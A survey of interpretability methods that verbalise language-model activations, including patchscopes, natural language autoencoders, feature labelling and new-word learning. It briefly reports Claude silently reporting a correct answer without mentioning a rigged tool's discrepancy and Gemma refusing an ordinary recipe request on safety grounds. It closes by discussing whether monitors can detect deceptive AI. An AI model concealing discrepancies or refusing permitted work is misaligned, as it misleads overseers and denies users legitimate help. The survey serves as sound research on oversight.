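A sentence such as "the gripper closes on the glass with about two newtons" can give a force that the word "gentle" can't. Sentences could also avoid several of the losses that a short list of tokens causes. "A red cube beside a blue sphere" makes clear which colour goes with which shape, "a line tilted by 37 degrees" distinguishes that line from one at 41 degrees, and a name such as "prompt injection" can appear whole. A long description can also hold more information than a short list. At up to 15 bits per token, 500 tokens could carry up to 7,500 bits, although ordinary English carries much less because it is so predictable.

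A sentence still can't restore information that the activation has already lost, and even a long description of an unusual surface may fit many other surfaces. Sentences also add a source of error. A logit lens finds its words by fixed arithmetic, but a sentence has to be written by a language model, and some of the text may come from what that model learned in training instead of from the activation.

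### Patchscopes

The simplest way to get a sentence is to have the model describe its own activation. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, do this by moving the activation into a different prompt. They first run the model on a source prompt, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and copy the activation at one layer and position, here the last token. An optional function f then converts the copy, for example into the coordinates of another model. Next they run a target prompt that contains a placeholder, x. When the computation reaches a chosen layer, they overwrite the activation at x:

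activation at x ← f(activation copied from the source prompt)

The model continues from there and generates text as usual. To get descriptions, the researchers used a target prompt with three names, each followed by a short description, and then x. With Vicuna 13B, an open language model, copies from successive layers gave these descriptions of x, slightly shortened:

| Layer of the copied activation | Generated description |
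|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles |

The last token of the source prompt is "Wales", and the descriptions show the model gradually combining it with the words before it. Vocabulary readouts usually show no clear pattern in layers this early.

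The answer depends on the target prompt. Suppose the copied activation comes from the word "France". If the target prompt is a list of tokens, each written twice, the model will probably write "France". "The capital of x is" should give "Paris", and "Tell me facts about x" should give a paragraph. All three answers would be reasonable, but the activation only has to identify the country. It need not contain the word "Paris", because the layers after the patch can look up the capital.

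Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the later computation can add information. The method guarantees only that nothing more from the source prompt gets in. The logit lens is a special case of a patchscope in which f changes nothing and the copy goes straight into the last layer, so no remaining layers can add information, but none can generate a sentence either.

On 12 tasks with GPT-J, such as naming a company's chief executive or a country's currency, patchscopes did significantly better than trained probes on six and significantly worse on one. For chief executives, patchscopes scored 47.8% and probes 5.0%. But half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe, and a patchscope succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer. The patchscope could also use whatever GPT-J had learned about companies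 in training. So the chief executive result shows that the activation identified the company, but not that it contained the executive's name.

The target prompt can also contaminate the description. Across 400 names, the generated descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers, then slowly less similar. The researchers suspect that when they patched a later layer, the model could still attend to the original placeholder in earlier layers.

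### Scoring whole phrases

A patchscope's answer may also follow familiar word associations. If the activation represented a blue banana, a prompt asking for the fruit's colour might still give "yellow". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which such associations overrode the patched activation. The paper's method, Concept Lens, falls between token lists and free text. A language model proposes phrases, but a separate calculation measures how well each phrase fits the activation.

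In one example, the model has to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and "black hole" is the unstated intermediate step. The Jacobian lens shows "black" in eighth place, but that word could equally be part of "black coffee". Concept Lens gives the model the original sentence and the word "black", and the model proposes completions such as "black hole".

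To score a phrase, the method places it in a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the phrase and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The model's activations during the sentence about Paris still carry a trace of the phrase. The method subtracts the usual activations at those positions and averages what remains. It then converts the result to the layer under study and compares its direction with that of the original activation. The score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to propose the phrase. Word order affects the vector, so "black hole" and "hole black" get different vectors, whereas adding up their token vectors would give the same result for both.

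Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 sentences with five models. The right phrase reached the top ten for 36.6% of sentences when the Jacobian lens supplied the first words, and for 54.5% when the R-lens, another token-level method, supplied them. With the template lens, which needs a list of phrases in advance, the figure was 21.7%. Most failures occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When the researchers added it, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases, depending on the model and lens.

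The separate score is a safeguard because a fluent proposal that doesn't match the activation should rank low. But the proposals come partly from the sentence the model was reading. An image patch has no such sentence, so the method would need another source of proposals.

### Verbalizers that answer questions

Patchscopes use a model without further training. Other researchers train a model, called a verbalizer, to read activations. In LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, the verbalizer receives an activation and a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training activations as coming from conversations in which an instruction fixes the right answer. For example, if a user has told the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, the researchers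 know what the verbalizer should answer when asked how the assistant will engage the user.

Activation Oracles, by Karvonen and colleagues, add an earlier stage of training on more general tasks, such as reproducing the text that led to an activation. They can then answer many kinds of question, including some about secrets that researchers trained into a model and that never appeared in the conversation. This is an advantage over a probe, which recovers only the property it was trained on. But the training needs activations with known answers, which are easy to make for an instruction but hard for an intention or an unfamiliar texture.

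The verbalizer can also guess an answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering verbalizers and found that simple rewording shifted test scores by up to 10% in either direction. In one case, the source conversation was about bypassing electronic locks, but the verbalizer confidently explained how memorable a brand name was. The training used a minimal recipe and one narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

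A verbalizer's correct answer may not come from the activation either. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, summarises a study by Millicent Li and colleagues, who found that existing tests of verbalizers can be solved from the conversation alone, and that the descriptions often reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge instead of that of the model under study.

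### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need questions or known answers. An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation in place of one token's embedding and generates an explanation of up to 500 tokens, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor estimates the activation from this explanation alone. It contains the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map.

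Training from plain copies didn't work because the verbalizer had never received such an activation as input and wrote nonsense. The researchers instead began with text summaries written by Claude, training the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for explanations that led to accurate reconstructions and penalized it for drifting too far from its initial style.

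The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance from the mean activation)

Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.75, 0.25) for the first and (0.25, 0.75) for the second, each squared error is 0.125, and the FVE is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75. Always returning the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

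The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of about 0.6 to 0.8. This isn't comparable to the figure for the J-space, which holds at most a tenth of the variance, because the J-space figure comes from adding a few fixed vectors. The NLA's reconstructor is a large part of a language model, and it can process a summary of a text much as the original model processed the text. Plain summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, before any reinforcement learning. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean the explanation contains 70% of what the activation encodes. FVE also did not track usefulness across models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of five tests of its explanations.

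Two models trained together might develop a private code that only looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The explanations can also guide interventions. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit a mouse instead, then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between them to the model's own activation made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect,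 but the first result still shows that the explanation described something the model used to choose its rhyme.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation, because text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be false about it. They imagine an explanation which claims that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for reconstruction. The second, which is about what the activation does, could be removed or replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, with little effect on the score. Any effect would depend on how far the change in wording moved the reconstruction, not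 on whether the claim was true.

They contrast this with testing by intervention. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The intervention could have shown that the explanation was wrong, but the result matched the prediction.

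The evidence from the rabbit experiment also came from changing the model's activation and watching its output. Editing the explanation changed the rhyme, which seems to answer the objection, but the FVE would have been just as high for a false explanation that led to the same reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tested whether the reconstructor relies more on true claims than false ones. They deleted claims one at a time, and deleting true ones increased the error more on average. However, the trend was noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Šekrst and Geld add that all of these claims were about the text the model had read, such as its topic, and not about what the activation does.

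### "Trademark" or "copyright"

Denamganaï tested the objection directly in October 2026, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations. The experiment gave the reconstructor several candidate explanations for an activation and counted how often the NLA's own explanation led to a closer reconstruction than a rival did. This test favors the NLA, because a person reading the explanation can't compare it with the activation.

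The NLA's explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of activations from other conversations. It won only 60.2% of comparisons against versions of itself with one claim changed, such as copyright compliance in place of trademark compliance. Chance is 50%, and the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%.

Changing one claim in an explanation increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees on average. Lightly rewording the explanation while keeping every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, and substituting an explanation from another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The error therefore increased more for a faithful paraphrase than for a false statement in nearly the original words.

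The 60.2% figure may understate the reconstructor's ability. Denamganaï treated the NLA's own explanation as true and checked only that the altered claim had no basis in the conversation. NLA explanations contain many false claims, so both versions may have been false in some pairs, and no judge could do better than chance on such pairs. The activation also may not have encoded the difference between trademark and copyright. The test covers one NLA and 35 usable conversations, and like the deletion test, it covers only claims about the text.

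Denamganaï summarises an experiment by Zhang and Turner that doesn't depend on the original explanation being true. They trained two NLAs for the same model but started one of them from implausible explanations. At the end of training, the FVE was 0.70 for the ordinary NLA and 0.68 for the other. A language model judged 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the other's, so a tenfold difference in plausibility hardly affected reconstruction. Training had also made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible, since 21% were judged plausible at the start. Together with Denamganaï's results, this is good evidence for Šekrst and Geld's central point that a high FVE gives little assurance that the individual statements are true.

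### What the explanations add

An explanation can still be useful if some of its claims are false. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested whether the explanations contained knowledge that the model doesn't give when asked. They asked Qwen to identify bloggers' age groups from their posts, the periods of old books, and the native languages of people who had written essays in English, wording each question 32 ways. For nearly every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from a few NLA explanations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. The explanations revealed conclusions that Qwen had encoded but didn't report.

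This is more than a simple summary would give, but a writer's native language is still a fact about the text's origin. A second test came closer to measuring what an activation does. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to tell from the NLA's explanation whether the mark had caused the error. The researchers checked the judge's answer against what Qwen did when they ran the question again without the misleading mark.

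Scores on this test rose only during the first 100 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. The verbalizer may not be at fault, because one activation may not contain enough information to predict what the model would have done otherwise. Bazzani and Mossing point to other work in which several methods for reading activations, including NLAs, predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than the transcript alone did.

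Longer training made some explanations less useful even as reconstruction improved. The verbalizer became worse at revealing the period of a book and at naming a plausible technique for a maths problem that Qwen had solved without writing out its steps. These details may help a person more than they help the reconstructor.

Bazzani and Mossing therefore added a short final stage of training, in which a judge rewarded claims that the text supported and penalised those it contradicted. The explanations became substantially more accurate, with little loss of performance on most other tests. When the researchers had used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the explanations became vague. The judge can check only claims about the text, so this method can't directly correct a false account of the model's reasoning.

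### Reading for themes

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises looking for themes in NLA explanations rather than taking each sentence at face value, and confirming findings by other methods. It gives the example of an explanation that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it.

Some evidence supports reading this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations against the source texts and found that claims about the general topic were right more often than specific ones. For a text about Korean historical records, an explanation gave the correct dynasty but also named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true.

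To confirm the explanations, the researchers used methods that don't rely on them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of which internal features influenced the output supported this.

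The researchers could show only that themes are reliable for claims about the text, and a verbalizer that just summarises the text would get those right too. Anurin, whose work Denamganaï also summarises, found that released NLAs act largely as summarisers. A theme about the model itself, such as "the model is planning a rhyme", needs separate evidence. Šekrst and Geld point out that such evidence is hardest to get for hidden aims, which are among the things safety audits use NLAs to look for.

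They also suggest a way to check single claims that takes less work, based on the rabbit experiment. One can edit the claim and compare the reconstructions from the original and edited text. If they are the same, the FVE doesn't support the claim, which should count as unverified. If they differ, one can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether its behaviour changes as expected if the claim is true.

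### Images, sound and movement

All of these tests of patchscopes and NLAs used activations from text. In other modalities, the closest methods read activations as words or pass them to a model that already accepts them. For instance, *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) finds the attention heads that help a vision-language model read letters in pictures, combines their weights into one matrix, and applies it before the logit lens. The result is still a list of words for each visual token, as with the logit lens, but this method gives words from the start of the language model. Editing activations along the directions these heads read made Qwen3-VL-2B describe an ant as an iPod on a plant stem.

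An image captioner can be a patchscope under Ghandeharioun and colleagues' definition. Their example is Merullo and colleagues' system, in which the linear connector serves as f. Its captions are whole sentences, but they could still name the wrong animal species.

Verbalizers can handle some vectors that were not in their training data. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs the results of word arithmetic, such as king − man + woman. The explanations named the expected word ("queen" in this example) 80–87% of the time when the activations came from the words' own positions, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The NLAs also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models, with a noticeable loss only for the largest. But all of these vectors were closely related to text activations.

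An image activation may be much less familiar to the verbalizer. Every activation in an NLA's training followed some text, so the verbalizer always had a text to summarise, and training rewarded it for writing a few fluent passages each time. Given a visual token for rough stone, it might describe an article about geology. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), about 40% of visual tokens stay nearly the same whatever the picture shows, so they would give the verbalizer almost nothing to describe. It would probably still write a fluent explanation for each of them, much as Qwen2-Audio's decoder produced a memorised sentence when Glazer and colleagues gave it unfamiliar audio activations.

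A low FVE on visual tokens would suggest that an NLA handles them poorly, though its explanations could be false even if the FVE were high. Training the NLA on image activations should help, and would also show roughly how much of a visual token a few hundred words can convey, provided that paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction. Explaining every image position would take a lot of computation, because 500 tokens for each of LLaVA's 576 positions comes to 288,000 tokens per picture for a single layer. To apply an NLA to the action expert in a robot model, researchers would first need a way to feed the expert's activations to a language model, since the two use different coordinates.

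The test that separated "trademark" from "copyright" would suit these activations because researchers can control what a picture or recording contains. They could photograph a rough and a smooth version of the same stone, or record one sentence said sincerely and sarcastically. A person who saw only the explanation would then have to pick the right version. If the explanation were "a grey stone" for both photographs, it would be true but wouldn't help the person choose between them.

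## What it takes to name a feature

A description can be true, like "a grey stone" for both photographs, and still be a poor name, because a useful name has to support predictions. A description names a feature for an audience if it lets them predict, to a stated accuracy, when the feature is active, and a feature is nameable for that audience if such a description exists. One way to state the accuracy is:

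balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active cases judged active + share of inactive cases judged inactive)

If a feature is active on 1% of image patches, someone who always answers "inactive" is right 99% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. A name's usefulness also depends on its audience, since "Sicilian Defence" helps a chess player predict a feature but means nothing to most other people. The audience must predict without seeing the model's activations, because otherwise "whatever activates this feature" would name every feature.

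A feature's name can be a phrase rather than a single token. The dictionary entry that responds to the first digit of a page range in a citation is an example, and anyone who reads that description can predict when it will respond. People can also name a feature that the model can't report. They have a word for whispering and recognise it easily, and probes of Qwen2-Audio could tell speaking styles apart, but the model's own descriptions of tone hardly changed with the delivery. A probe may even find a feature that people can't name. An experiment described below shows that image classifiers can learn patterns that nobody can see in the photographs.

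### Scoring a label by prediction

Researchers already score labels for features by prediction. They run a large collection of text through the model, gather the passages where a feature is most active, and ask a language model what these have in common. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the same procedure for images, sometimes with the inactive patches covered up. A second language model then reads the label and makes predictions about other examples. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare several ways of scoring these predictions, including:

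- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts how active the feature is at each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- **Detection:** the scorer judges which passages activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer judges whether marked tokens in a passage fit the label.

Here a language model takes the place of human readers. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the three scores correlated with human ratings at 0.59 to 0.69.

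A label can fit a feature's strongest examples and fail on the rest. Suppose a feature activates with a strength of 10 for golden retrievers, 6 for other dogs and 3 for other furry animals. The 20 strongest passages might all mention golden retrievers, and the language model would then generate the label "golden retrievers". This label would score very well on a test that mixed more golden retriever passages with random text. But if golden retrievers make up only 2% of the passages that activate the feature, the label misses the other 98%, and its balanced accuracy is about 51%.

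Labels can also be too broad. Suppose an edge detector responds only to arcs with a radius of 25 to 35 pixels. The label "curved edge" distinguishes these arcs from random patches, few of which contain a curve, but not from arcs with a radius of 10 or 100 pixels. The test in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) guards against both errors. It uses 20 active passages from four bands of activation strength, 10 inactive passages, and 10 near misses, where the activity stays below the threshold. Judging only whether a feature is on or off would still miss errors about how strongly it activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests scorers on labels that correctly state what activates a feature but reverse which cases activate it strongly and which moderately.

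A high score may not depend on the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features. The test builder had usually cropped the active examples so that the strongest token was in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, but the rule still scored 0.880 under a less favourable assumption about where they were. On passages cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right labels and at 0.013 when it read shuffled ones. So the labels carried information, but much less than the stored scores suggest.

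Scores for individual features are unstable too. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random set of examples, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. One good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature can be named.

The same kind of test works for robots. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tested descriptions of features in a robot-action model on 261 video clips. The average score was 0.76, where 0.5 is chance, and shuffling the descriptions lowered it by 0.17. One description scored below chance, at 0.42. Another scored 0.97, but descriptions of other features scored 0.92 on the same clips because many of them also mentioned carrying an object.

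Šekrst and Geld point out that a label with a perfect score may still describe something that merely accompanies what the feature responds to. If cows and grass always appear together in the test pictures, the label "grass" predicts a cow feature perfectly, but it would fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests labels on new material. A language model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the researchers run them through the model being studied. They also amplify the feature and check whether the output changes as the label implies.

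In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model to label a feature from its direction alone, without the examples. In the best set-up, an early layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, the new labels agreed with existing ones for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. At a late layer of a 1-billion-parameter model, they agreed for at most 11%. But the existing labels, which also served as training data, came from top examples, so agreement with them doesn't show that the method avoids their errors.

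### From a word to a measurement

Features differ in what people need in order to predict them. One existing word is enough for a dog, and a phrase is enough for the first digit of a page range. Some concepts need a new word that people learn from examples, as students of Mandarin learn the names of its tones, most of which are pitch contours. People may learn to recognise other features from examples without finding a definition that helps. Some features require a formula or an instrument.

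The same feature can need more or less than this, depending on how accurate the prediction has to be:

| Feature | What words can convey | What a close prediction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of a given curvature | "Curved edge" | The radius, and a ruler |
| Pitch contour | "Falls, then rises" | Examples, or pitch measured over time |
| Grip-force profile | "Gentle, then firm" | Force in newtons over time, from a sensor |
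| Chess concept | "Regrouping across the board" | Example positions, and an expert audience |
| Imperceptible image pattern | Almost nothing | A classifier that reads the pixels |

Curvature is easy to state exactly, as 1 divided by the radius, and anyone with a ruler can tell a radius of 30 pixels from one of 40. Grip force is harder to judge from video, because two grips can look identical but differ by several newtons. Even people who knew exactly which force profile to look for would need a sensor reading.

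### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should add words to the language instead of fitting models into the words it already has. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and machines have different concepts, and even a concept they seem to share probably differs in detail.
2. Understanding or controlling a machine requires communicating about these concepts.
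3. Communication works best with terms that are general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.
4. Existing words bring human concepts with them, while long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other words.
5. People therefore need new words, both for machine concepts and for human concepts they want to teach to machines.

They illustrate the difference in concepts with a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. It surprised top players, and nobody has yet explained the general idea behind it. Their example of a misleading word is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" suggests that the network has the human concept. A new name would remind researchers that the network's concept may differ from the human one.

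Hewitt and colleagues' argument is weakest on long descriptions. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but object that this would be like having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house", which would also rule out compounds such as "houseboat". That inconvenience is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't show that understanding is impossible without them. They also accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. The name "Feature 480" already lets people refer to a feature, and it becomes useful when examples or a definition let them predict the feature.

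Hewitt and colleagues disagree with people who expect the gap to close by itself as models improve. They argue that models with superhuman skills will probably have more concepts that people lack, and that people will still be unable to reason about images altered to fool a classifier.

They also trained a new word to stand for a machine's concept, answers that Gemma would itself rate highly. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave one in rich language. Asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. The effect on the ratings was small, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

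### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested new words more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B-IT. They froze the model, added a token to its vocabulary and trained only that token's embedding, using prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer" followed by answers of the desired kind. They did this for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, with 700 training questions and 100 test questions. They measured the effect as:

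share of gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of training answers − usual score)

They then asked the model what the word meant, replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description, and measured the effect again.

| In the prompt | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| New word | 92% |
| Long description | 83% |
| Best synonym the model gave | 39% |
| First synonym the model gave | 25% |

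For these concepts at least, the paragraph-long descriptions in existing vocabulary did almost as well as the new words. Gemini compiled the descriptions from the model's answers to a questionnaire.

Some of the synonyms worked for no reason a person would recognise. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The word seems to convey brevity to both models, though a person would not predict short answers from it.

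People already had words for all seven concepts, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can learn a new word for a human concept. A harder concept, "likely", is closer to a machine concept. An answer is "likely" if Gemini assigns it a higher probability than a reference answer, which people have no obvious way to judge by reading. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers were "likely", compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt.

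Brevity may explain much of this, because 63% of the answers to the new word were also short, and asking only for short answers produced "likely" ones 72% of the time. But when the researchers asked for answers with more numbers, adding the word for "likely" raised the share that qualified from 10% to 24%, although only 4% were short. So the word seems to convey something beyond length. The study doesn't test whether people could learn to recognise it.

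### Learning from AlphaZero's moves

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many familiar chess concepts in its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unfamiliar ones, and the students in their study were people.

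They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. For each concept, they searched for a vector v with few non-zero entries that satisfied the following condition at every step, where z is the activation:

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

They then tested whether another network could learn each concept from example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because those vectors were not consistently easier to build from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games.

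Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or definitions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
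| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual calculation gives at least 0.32 when eight concepts improve and two get worse. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of improvement, but much weaker evidence than the reported error implies.

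It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. There was no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have started looking for more counterintuitive moves. Their experiments with networks make this more plausible. Networks trained on a concept's puzzles also improved more on random positions than networks trained on random positions did, so the puzzles may be good general training.

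The study tested whether players could find AlphaZero's move, but not whether they could recognize when a concept applied. A direct test of nameability would mix positions from two concepts and ask the players to sort them. If the players succeeded, the examples would have taught them a concept that the researchers struggled to put into words. The researchers describe one concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify.

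### Patterns that people can't see

Examples can teach people only what they can perceive. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied image features that are useful for classification but mean nothing to people. They define a feature f as useful if it correlates with the right label y, which is +1 or −1:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

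A useful feature is non-robust if tiny changes to the image, chosen to do the most damage, can destroy or reverse its correlation with the correct label. Such changes produce adversarial examples, which are images that look normal to people but that a classifier mislabels.

To show that non-robust features are real, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They might take a photograph of a dog, alter it imperceptibly until a classifier identified it as a cat, and label it "cat". To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. But a new classifier trained only on them correctly identified 63.3% of unaltered photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

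The new labels in that version were random. A stricter version gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned from the imperceptible changes, which must match patterns in real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

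Later studies narrowed this conclusion. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single model. Small rotations, crops and similar changes restored the right answer for 86% of these, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider non-robust features to be shortcuts that suit one way of training. They trained networks on these features by four methods. With the least successful method, the networks reached only 31% of the accuracy they reached with ordinary images, compared with 79% for robust features. A faithful explanation of a classifier that uses such a shortcut would still have to include the shortcut.

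*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes an explanation that is more compatible with features having names. Models store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose an alteration to an image activates 100 features by 0.1 each, and each feature's direction has an overlap of 0.1 with the direction for "cat". Each feature adds only 0.01 to "cat", but together they add 1. The alteration looks like noise, even though each of the 100 features might have an ordinary name. In small artificial models, more overlap made attacks more effective. The evidence from a real image classifier is indirect, because Gorton and Lewis could not control the overlap there.

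People are also slightly sensitive to these patterns. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version the networks scored higher for that category about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. That accuracy, roughly 55 of 100 pairs, is far too low to predict when a feature is active.

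### When a new word is enough

Science has a good precedent for the view that language can grow to cover any feature worth knowing. Nobody can see a volt, but the word is useful because anyone can measure voltage. Researchers could likewise name an imperceptible image pattern, build a detector for it, and say that one classifier relies on it more than another. If people may use instruments, they can also name grip-force profiles and exact pitch contours.

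The opposing view is that the predictions in these cases come from the instrument rather than from knowing the name. If running a detector is the only way to tell whether a photograph contains the pattern, the name is just a label for the detector's output, and a person who knows it still can't predict anything by looking. The word "volt" is more useful because it belongs to a theory. Someone who knows that doubling the voltage across a resistor doubles the current can predict the new current before measuring it. Without a comparable theory for an image pattern, a new word lets researchers refer to the pattern but gives them little to reason with.

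## Whether safety-relevant features can be put into words

Nobody needs a name for every pattern in a photograph, but people who watch AI systems for danger would like to recognise a few features reliably, such as an intention to deceive or a plan to cover up a mistake. English already has words for these. The hope that a readout will show the words in time rests on three claims:

1. Seriously harmful conduct needs flexible planning, because the model has to fit its actions to an unfamiliar situation.
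2. Flexible planning passes through internal states that the model could put into words.
3. A vocabulary readout shows those states.

If all three are true, someone who monitors the words will see the danger. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses a broader version of this argument, which is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but its internal processes seem much harder to fake. The post's writer once found this convincing but now rejects it, because the argument recognises the flaws of behavioural tests but assumes that interpretability has none as deep.

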